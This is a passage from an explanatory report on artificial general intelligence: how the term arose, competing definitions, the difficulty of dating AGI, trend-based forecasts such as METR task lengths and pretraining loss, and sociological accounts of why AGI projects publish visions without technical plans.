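# Visions and Timelines for Artificial General Intelligence: Why Projects Publish Them, What They Are Used For and How They Have Fared

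## What AGI projects publish: visions, roadmaps, plans and dates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Unlike a program built only to play chess, an AGI could learn chess, do accounts and pick up an unfamiliar trade. Researchers have pursued this goal under several names since the 1950s, and for most of that time nobody knew how to build such a system. They still published descriptions of a world with thinking machines, lists of stages toward it, designs and, very often, dates. As of December 2026, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and much of the disagreement is about what the term means.

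### One name, several finishing lines

OpenAI defines AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", and Google defines it differently (TechRadar, *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI*, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

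A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One with no lasting memory cannot score above 90% on the second, but it might do most paid work if it kept good notes. A system that matched a well-educated adult in every area could still lack an actuary's specialist knowledge, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude.

Other definitions of AGI are easier or harder to meet, so people who agree about what today's machines can do can still give different dates. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2026 that AGI already existed. His standard was an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reported that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind requires the full cognitive range of the human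 brain. In Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI in two to three years, having said three to five earlier in 2026.

Surveys show that this effect can be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compares answers to two similar-sounding questions in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

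Companies choose their own definitions of AGI, and some scholars distrust their choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition that fits their own roadmap, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls vendor definitions "very clearly political instruments". That may be too harsh, since a company that sells software to businesses has honest reasons to measure AGI by paid work. Differing definitions also don't fully explain disagreements over dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different dates.

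### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a person in essentially any industrial or military operation.

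The people who made the name stick knew nothing of that paper. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. That is the story in Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, tell it a little differently: Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss coined the term together. Goertzel's version has more detail and gives the credit away, so it is probably the better guide. (The book came out in 2005, 2006 or 2007, depending on whose account one follows.)

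From the 1970s most of the AI field turned to special-purpose programs, and the people who adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" included "general" because they thought the field had abandoned its original goal. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an insider's online introduction to the field (Wang, 2007), explains that many of them saw AGI as the original "AI" under a new name. About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. Mainstream AI did not share their outlook, so they started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and founded a society. They never agreed on a definition. Wang and Goertzel's 2007 definition required only the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A machine could meet it while knowing as little as a small child, so it sets a different goal from the other definitions, possibly one that would be reached much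 earlier.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects based in 37 countries. The same institute's 2017 survey had found 45, but applying the wider 2020 search to 2017 raised that figure to 70, so the field had barely grown. About half of the 72 projects were in private corporations, and almost half were in the United States. More than half professed a humanitarian goal. Many meant to sell AGI as a product, though few of those gave profit as an aim. The count is a lower bound, because the survey searched only open sources and mostly in English, but it is also broad, because it included brain simulations and did not require projects to aim for human-level AI.

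They also kept a list, separate from the 72, of many projects that said they focused on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. As far as an outsider could tell, these projects had produced nothing beyond the announcement.

By 2020 the older AGI community was no longer the centre of the field. Legg had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, began to produce impressive results from about 2012, and big companies started to describe those results as steps towards AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI were two of the four largest projects in the 2020 survey, and the other two were academic brain-simulation efforts in Lausanne. The largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Wang complains that after ChatGPT many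 people came to treat AGI and large language models as the same thing. Goertzel leads the AGI Society, which still runs the older community's annual conference. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he gave 2029 as the date for AGI.

### Four kinds of document

Projects large and small put out four kinds of text, and a single document may mix them.

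A vision describes a future system and its effects for readers outside the project. Voss and Jovanović ask the reader to imagine a computer with the knowledge of a cancer specialist, and then a million copies of it working on the disease. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hassabis described his vision in two steps: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." These visions give funders an idea of what their money might buy, but they give engineers no guidance on what to do next.

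A roadmap is an ordered list of milestones, with or without dates, by which to judge progress. OpenAI has an internal roadmap with five levels. The fourth is "Innovators", AI that can aid in invention, according to R&D World's *Decades before OpenAI conceived of AI "innovators"*. The AGI community's best-known attempt at a roadmap is *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). Its twelve contributors arranged seven test scenarios along the path of human mental development, from birth to adulthood, without dates. They acknowledged that a technology roadmap usually runs from a known starting point to a desired result, and that they had begun with neither a well-defined start nor a destination that everyone accepted.

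A technical plan is a design specific enough that someone else could start building it and find out whether it works. In Wang's account, a typical AGI project includes a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model of that theory in symbols, and an implementation in software or hardware. One such plan from Wang's list is AERA, a design for agents that start from a small "seed" of code. A scheduler runs many lines of reasoning in parallel, by priority, while the agent builds small causal models of its experience and uses them to predict how to reach its goals.

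AIXI is a mathematical theory of the ideal agent that combines a formal theory of prediction with a formal theory of decision. It specifies the agent exactly, but the agent is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could ever run it, so the specification is not by itself a plan for building AGI.

A timeline is a date, a range of dates or a probability distribution over dates for reaching a stated capability. Examples are Goertzel's date of 2029 and Hassabis's range of two to three years.

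Projects can publish a date without a design, or a design without a date. Gubrud's 1997 paper gives a rough date, with AGI possible in the first few decades of the 21st century, but no design. The date rests on a projection of computer power in which machines would match brains for the same cost within a few decades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", also without giving a design. AERA is a design with no year, and Adams and colleagues offer stages with neither a year nor a design.

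Voss and Jovanović complain that very little AI research forms an identifiable step in a detailed overall plan for AGI, and that generative AI does not. Voss has a rival approach to promote, and the progress of language models since 2023 has weakened the pair's broader prediction that such systems were extremely unlikely to grow into AGI with minor enhancements. Their separate point about plans holds up better, though a laboratory can make fast progress without a published plan for reaching AGI, or may have a plan that it keeps private. Altman wrote in 2025 that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, which implies that a plan exists but does not describe it.

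### What a date means

Nobody can judge a prediction such as "AGI by 2030" right or wrong without resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, have proposed ten very different tasks as criteria, with success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues can also serve as criteria, but it is looser because assessors mark by hand and may use whatever tests are best at the time.

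In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" without saying which model had begun it, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). A week later the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

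The evidence for Astra was considerable. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system has to work out the goal for itself, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. When a project decides that it has met its own goal, outsiders cannot show that it is wrong unless the criteria were fixed beforehand.

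Some predictions are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the answers would not apply after a world war. For a project, the usual condition is money, as in AGI in ten years if someone pays for it. The prediction goes untested if nobody pays, and if a funder pays only half, the two sides can dispute whether the condition was met. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts with explicit conditions, because an official given only a 20% chance of some event cannot tell whether any decision would change the odds.

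Different dates can honestly summarise the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2030, 25% in 2040, 25% in 2060 and 20% in 2120. The mode, or most likely date, is 2030. The median is 2040, because the cumulative probability passes 50% there. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 2058. A newspaper that reports that the forecaster "expects AGI in 2030" is giving a date that the forecaster thinks is 70% likely to pass without AGI. If the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving, the mean is undefined, but the mode and median can still exist.

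Müller and Bostrom's results show a similar gap between people. Each respondent gave a personal median, the year by which they thought human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing. The median of those answers was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Answers could range from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late ones can raise the mean a lot. Respondents from the AGI conferences had the same median, 2040, and a mean of 2073. Their median year for a 10% chance was 2022. That year passed without human-level AI, but this doesn't count against their forecast, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

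This report asks three questions about the visions, roadmaps, plans and dates published over the past seventy years. Why do projects publish them for a system that they don't yet know how to build? What do the projects, their funders and their recruits use them for? What had happened by the time the predicted dates arrived?

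## Why it is hard to date a system that nobody has built

A date for AGI usually rests on someone's judgement, because there is no earlier AGI to time and no agreed way to tell how much work remains. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded on theoretical grounds that experts should be bad at this kind of judgement, before they had checked anyone's track record.

### What experts need in order to predict well

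Armstrong and Sotala began with psychologists' research on experts in many fields. Experts do well at some tasks and badly at others, and features of the task explain much of the difference. One of the most important features is feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out within a day whether the forecast was right. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AGI would arrive in 2020 had to wait thirty years to find out.

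Experts judge better when they have many similar cases to learn from, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once. They also judge better when they can break a problem into parts. A builder can price a house by adding up foundations, walls and roof, because builders have made all of these before. AI researchers have no agreed list of AGI's parts, and they disagree about today's language models, which some think are most of the way there and others think are a detour. Armstrong and Sotala listed ten features of a task that help experts judge it well, and found only one that clearly favours people who date AGI, which is that everyone expects them to make some mistakes.

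Disagreement among experts makes the problem worse. People listen to experts because their training and experience should give them insight. If large groups with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training can't explain those conclusions, and an outsider has no good way to choose between the groups. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported much the same pattern among AI forecasters.

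Forecasters also don't know what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala separate "grind", meaning lots of hard work and money, from insight, meaning ideas that nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well. Video games take a lot of creative work, yet studios' release dates are rarely absurd, though often too early. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove in the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that was still open when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, but they seldom tried to say when someone would prove it. If AGI needs new ideas, nobody can say what those ideas will be about.

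One popular argument skips this problem by assuming that AGI will arrive in about the year when computers match the brain's processing power. The argument can be right only if AGI needs no new insight, and people who make it often don't state that assumption. The rough date Gubrud gave in 1997 rested on this sort of projection.

This argument counts as heavily against a confident prediction of "not this century" as against a confident "by 2030". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone who dates AGI should allow for much more uncertainty, and the 95 dated predictions they then examined strengthened that view.

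They also thought that experts could predict better by breaking the problem up, making interim predictions that can be checked soon, and writing down an explicit model. In fields where experts do badly, a simple formula made from their own criteria often beats them.

### A roadmap with units and a roadmap without them

The semiconductor industry successfully dated its future products for decades. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would go on doubling. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, though the doubling slowed after the first decade. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps with numerical targets for each generation of chips. Engineers often didn't know how they would hit the later targets, but they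 knew exactly what the targets were, could measure how close they had come, and had a product to sell at every stage.

A trend can hold for a long time by luck. To test for this, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They apply the test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who uses the timing of past revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict the next one. With less coal in Europe, the industrial revolution might have come much later, so the timing looks partly accidental. Moore's law does better on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change to history that would have stopped it, provided that civilisation survived and there was a market economy.

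The AGI community's roadmap had no units of this kind. Adams and colleagues offered a rule of thumb instead. A system that did well in several of their scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the human competencies they listed, would show interesting progress. At 50% its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% that they were almost there. They admitted that this was not a rigorous measure of progress toward AGI.

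They also saw that a team could cheat by writing a separate narrow program for each task and adding a switch to choose between them. A more serious problem is that a system that meets half of the requirements may be impossible to extend to meet the rest, a warning that Adams and colleagues quote from the AI researchers Laird and Wray. A chip with half the target density is halfway to the goal, but a robot that can do half of what a preschool child can do might be a year from doing the rest, or its design might never allow it to.

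### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, one of the twelve contributors to that roadmap, thinks the trouble may lie in general intelligence itself. His cognitive synergy hypothesis is that the parts of an AGI depend on each other to work. A mind holds several kinds of knowledge, such as facts, skills and memories of events, and in Goertzel's designs each kind has its own learning process. Any process working alone soon faces more possibilities than it can search. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), the processes must help each other past these bottlenecks. For example, a robot planning how to open a jar could rule out most of its options by remembering the last jar it opened.

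Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, illustrate the consequences with an imaginary AGI that has ten components. It has human-level intelligence with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They don't claim that any real list of ten exists. They also propose a stronger hypothesis, "tricky" cognitive synergy, which says that for any given task, some simple special-purpose program will beat the unfinished AGI. One reason might be that parts that have to cooperate are harder to build than parts that work alone, which was their experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's own AGI project.

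If an AGI works only once nearly all its components are in place, it is very hard to set milestones. For example, in the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine goes into an ordinary house and works out how to make coffee. Some AGI researchers think that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass. Others expect that clever special-purpose engineering could be enough. A real AGI project with six of its ten components in place would fail the test, and its builders would learn little from the failure. Its abilities would stay close to zero for years and then rise sharply, so a forecaster would have nothing to extrapolate.

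The hypothesis also makes failure hard to detect. Because of synergy, a project on the right path should have weak interim results, but so will a project on the wrong path. Weak results are therefore no evidence either way, and a project could continue for decades without giving its founders or funders a reason to stop. Goertzel and Wigmore advise developers not to worry much about compelling intermediate results, because "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use". They say that they would love to have a good test and aren't trying to avoid one, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a funder who looks only at the results can't tell whether the theory is sound or just an excuse for a lack of progress.

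Designers could get some evidence on a smaller scale. If components help each other past bottlenecks, two of them together should solve some problem that neither can solve alone. A team could name the problem in advance and say how much better the pair should do. That would be a fair milestone, even if the pair was no help in making coffee. Richard Loosemore, commenting on the essay, suggested a different check, asking for a system's whole history of learning a skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could fake the history by building in the finished skill and revealing it step by step.

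Language models provide the best evidence against cognitive synergy, at least as a claim about every route to AGI. GPT-5 could not store new long-term memories, one of the ten abilities on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, yet people still found it useful for a great deal of work. Goertzel could answer that abilities measured from outside are not the same as internal components, and that the rest of the way to AGI may need components that such models lack.

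Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) states that the field lacks empirical tools for judging how close AGI is. It proposes scoring AI systems on ten cognitive abilities against a representative sample of adults. If the scores rise one at a time, and each rise makes the system more useful, synergy matters less than Goertzel supposed.

### Six stages at 80%

Suppose that a project does have a list of six stages, each of which has to finish before the next can start and has an 80% chance of finishing on time. If the stages are independent, the chance that all six finish on time is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, so the project will probably be late even though each stage will probably be on time. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance, each stage would need about 96%.

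Slack in the schedule raises the chance of finishing on time, because an early finish at one stage can make up for a late one at another. A forgotten stage lowers it, and people who plan a system that nobody has built are likely to forget something. Adding a seventh stage at 80% brings the chance down to 21%.

Delays are rarely independent, though, because one cause can hold up every stage. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the project's basic approach is sound, in which case each stage has a 95% chance of finishing on time. If the approach is unsound, each stage has only a 35% chance. Each stage still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all six are on time is now about 55%. Correlation raises this chance because the stages tend to finish on time together.

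Bad outcomes cluster too. The chance that three or more stages run late rises from about 10% to about 22%. If the stages were independent, a late first stage would have no bearing on the second. In the correlated example, it raises the chance that the approach is unsound from 25% to 81% and cuts the second stage's chance of being on time from 80% to 46%. A project that misses its first milestone and moves every later date back by the same amount is treating the delay as bad luck, when it may be a sign that the approach doesn't work.

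With an "if funded" clause, the 26% for independent stages applies only if the money arrives. If there is a 50% chance of funding and the project can't meet its date without it, the chance that the system exists on time is 13%. The 26% is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay, but anyone else who wants to know what will happen needs the 13%. The clause also takes a common cause of correlated delay out of the forecast, because if the money comes late, all six stages slip together and the project can say that its condition wasn't met.

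### Ways of producing a date

Forecasters have several ways of arriving at a date for AGI, and each way depends on assumptions that can fail.

| Method | What the forecaster assumes | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Staged plan | The list of stages is complete and someone will pay for them all | When a stage falls due |
| Hardware extrapolation | Enough computing power will do, without new insight | Soon for the hardware, but perhaps decades later for AGI |
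| Expert opinion | Experience of AI research carries over to predicting AGI | Often after decades |
| Length of task a model can finish | Growth continues, and longer test tasks mean broader ability | Within months for the trend, later for the link to AGI |
| Pretraining loss | Loss keeps falling, and better prediction of text brings new abilities | Within months for the trend, later for the link to AGI |

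Staged plans are strongest when the remaining work requires only sustained effort rather than new insights. Armstrong and Sotala thought that plans to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer were among the few to show this convincingly. Such plans also include predictions that researchers can check along the way. Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast that used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation AGI would need, is an elaborate version of the old hardware argument.

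The last two methods rely on measured trends, which forecasters have used widely since 2025. Before then, benchmarks were poorly suited to long forecasts because models soon got nearly everything right on each test, and scores on the harder test that replaced it weren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got around this by timing human experts on easy and hard problems to put them all on one scale. METR then estimates the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time.

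By this measure, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 could do 4-minute tasks, and GPT-5 could do 3-hour tasks, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

This answers much of what Armstrong and Sotala complained about. The scale is measured in hours of human work. New AI models arrive every few months, so forecasters soon find out whether the line was right and can try again. They can also build explicit forecasting models that other people can check. A February 2026 model in METR's *Notes*, with only eight parameters, forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

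The dates still depend heavily on the slope of the line. METR first estimated that task length doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the group's 2026 update, gives about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of human work, in mid-2030 at the slower rate and in spring 2028 at the faster one. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the faster rate alone, that range puts the date anywhere from summer 2027 to summer 2028.

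Even a correct trend line would not give a date for AGI. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph covers only software tasks and uses a success threshold of only 50%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, a computer can score all of METR's tasks, and none involves working with other agents. METR also found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass one popular benchmark's tests.

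Data from inside the companies strengthen the objection. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario AI 2027 would predict. This seriously weakens the benchmark as a forecast of what AI will do at work, though a few months of data from one company can't settle the long-run rate.

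A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, not how well it performs tasks. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. In 2011 Josh Jordan, a reader of Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest in text compression, wouldn't measure progress towards AGI. Goertzel answered that people would make moderate gains by tinkering, that dramatic gains would be really hard, and that anything in between might not be feasible. He admitted that the discussion was "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy".

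Fifteen years later there are many systems in between. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On this route, at least, partial progress was measurable and useful well before the end.

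But Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects "transformative" new ones at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. It is also uncertain when the loss will get that low. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

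Loss also does not reflect what happens after pretraining. In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their general capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

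Extrapolating from past results can still miss the effect of a new insight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability and finds that three of them sped up at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A straight line through the earlier results would have given dates that were too late, and nothing in those results showed that a change was coming.

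Anyone who extends such a line also assumes that the money will keep coming. The Indian Express reported that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. A forecaster who extends the line also assumes that the next models will help with research no more than the last ones did. A METR investigation at Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research.

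## Theories of why projects publish visions without technical plans

Many projects publish a vision of AGI without a technical plan, even though a date for AGI is so hard to justify that a careful project might say little about the future until it had a design others could check. The six main explanations address why projects publish a vision and why they do so without a plan, but most explain one better than the other.

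| Explanation | Why publish a vision? | Why no technical plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling promise | It brings money, staff and legitimacy | Critics find a vague promise harder to test |
| Vanguard vision | It gives the authors a say over which futures count as possible | Readers trust the authors' position instead |
| Deep hype | Uncertainty about AGI keeps investors interested | A plan would remove some of the uncertainty |
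| Missing ideas | No answer | Nobody knows enough to write one |
| Secrecy | No answer | Rivals or dangerous people could use it |
| Sincere belief | The public and governments need time to prepare | They can prepare without a design |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An executive can believe in a vision, profit from it and keep the technical plan secret, so evidence for one explanation is rarely evidence against the others.

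### Promises that help to come true

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about future technology change what people do now. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues that promises turn into requirements, and traces this in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations set the research agenda and protected the project. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup et al., 2006) describes the resulting loop, in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to be fulfilled.

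The best-known example of such a loop is a bank run. If enough depositors believe a bank will collapse, they withdraw their money and it collapses. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* applies the idea to technology, where a promise needs a problem that people agree is urgent and a promiser they have some reason to believe.

OpenAI's promise of AGI shows how the loop might run. In 2018 the company announced that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity", which covers any problem a listener cares about. In 2020 its researchers published evidence that language models improve as they get larger, and the success of ChatGPT made this look right to people who had never read the paper. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership, partly to fund the work and computers needed for AGI. More money allowed larger models, and better models made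 the promise easier to believe. In April 2025 investors led by SoftBank committed up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for any private technology start-up (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*).

By then, other people felt they had to act on the promise of AGI. Backers of Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre programme, justified it by the need to stay competitive in AI. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming may still feel obliged to join the race because rivals who expect it are already spending.

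Promisers also argue that it would be wrong to hold back. In 2004 an American commerce official said that trying to halt nanotechnology would be unethical because it might eradicate diseases and feed the hungry. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same argument for AI, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If listeners accept this, critics have to justify every delay, and the promiser no longer has to show that the technology will work.

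The OpenAI story also fits a simpler account, in which investors saw a very popular product and wanted a share of it. To favour the loop over that account, a historian would need to find money that arrived before results, funders who gave the promise as their reason for funding, or two equally able teams of which the one that promised less also raised less. A promise is not enough by itself, as the apparently idle projects in the 2020 survey show. Joly makes the same point about biotechnology, where a promise is unlikely to survive without support from specialists in the field, and genes may not behave as promised. When gene therapy disappointed, even the US Food and Drug Administration looked critically at biotechnology's wider promise.

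Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Mollick (2006) describes how the industry used the law to set production goals, then treated meeting them as confirmation of the law, though Mollick thinks much of the praise for it is misplaced. Most visions of AGI don't set measurable goals, and Joly argues that very general promises usually escape any test of their validity. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts insulin, a medicine with one narrow use that would be hard to promote again after a failure, with technologies whose uses are vague enough that promoters can move on to another one. A project that wants to keep its funding therefore has some reason not to publish a plan, since critics could use it to identify specific failures.

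### Missions that never flew

A promised project can organise people's work for decades without being carried out. Messeri and Vertesi (2015), in *The greatest missions never flown*, studied two flagship NASA missions that scientists and the agency had been proposing and deferring since the 1960s. Neither had flown, but planetary scientists directed their technology and research towards both as end goals. Messeri and Vertesi call this kind of shared story about where a field is going a "projectory".

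The plan to bring rocks back from Mars has a similar history. In a 2012 talk for the University of Notre Dame, Erik Conway, a historian at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said that the wish for Martian samples had driven the development of technology since at least the Viking landings of 1976. At the time, the only pieces of Mars on Earth were meteorites. Ceglowski writes in *What Happened With Mars Sample Return?* that the flagship mission to return samples has since collapsed.

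NASA's implausibly early schedule for landing astronauts on Mars gave a useful impression of momentum. By the time the earliest practical date for returning samples from Mars had slipped past 2040, the schedule had become a liability, because critics could ask why NASA should spend billions on half a kilo of soil that astronauts could collect in 2038. Ceglowski, in *Who is the Villain in Mars Sample Return?*, says that NASA's head could have admitted that no astronauts would get there before 2050, but refused to. Ceglowski is a hostile commentator, so his account of the motives is open to dispute.

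In the loop, a vision attracts effort and that effort makes the vision come true. These missions support the first claim, but in these cases the effort had not made the vision come true. A funder who sees laboratories, careers and budgets growing around a vision of AGI has evidence only that the vision attracts effort.

### Who gets to say what is possible

Stephen Hilgartner, a scholar of science and technology who has studied synthetic biology, uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future that the people closest to a technology describe with authority. The vanguard claims to know more than others and therefore to have the right to say which futures are possible and desirable. Outsiders who can't inspect the technology have to rely on the standing of the people presenting the vision.

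Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this to two essays from autumn 2024. One is Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and the other is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000. Barkett also uses the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne explain in *Shaping the future* as a society's shared vision of the future, which shapes its technology and is shaped by it in turn. The method is critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text includes, what it leaves out and how its wording supports the writer's position. Barkett finds four moves in both essays:

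- The author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history, with little sign that anyone chose it. Altman reduces decades of competing research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".
- The author admits risks, but the conclusion stays the same. Altman raises the loss of jobs and answers that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
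- The company seems necessary without any advertising. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and neither essay mentions competitors or revenue.

Barkett argues that rivals with different attitudes to risk have good reason to tell different stories. If they tell the same one, their shared position is probably a better explanation than their personalities.

Two essays are weak evidence for that conclusion, and Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. Barkett offers no contrasting case, such as a leading laboratory whose chief executive writes differently. One of the four matches is also weak. In the sentence that Barkett quotes as Altman disowning prophecy, Altman says only that the new age brings high-stakes challenges and "will not be an entirely positive story". That admits a risk, which is a separate item on Barkett's list.

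A political economist might say that the essays only keep the companies' valuations up and regulators calm. Barkett agrees that they do this, but thinks they also create a new role, that of trusted steward of humanity's future. To support that, a researcher would have to show that officials adopt the company leaders' picture of the future and ignore well-informed outsiders. There is some evidence against this. At the May 2023 US Senate hearing where Altman warned about the dangers of AGI, senators also heard Gary Marcus say that AGI was not close.

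### Uncertainty as an asset

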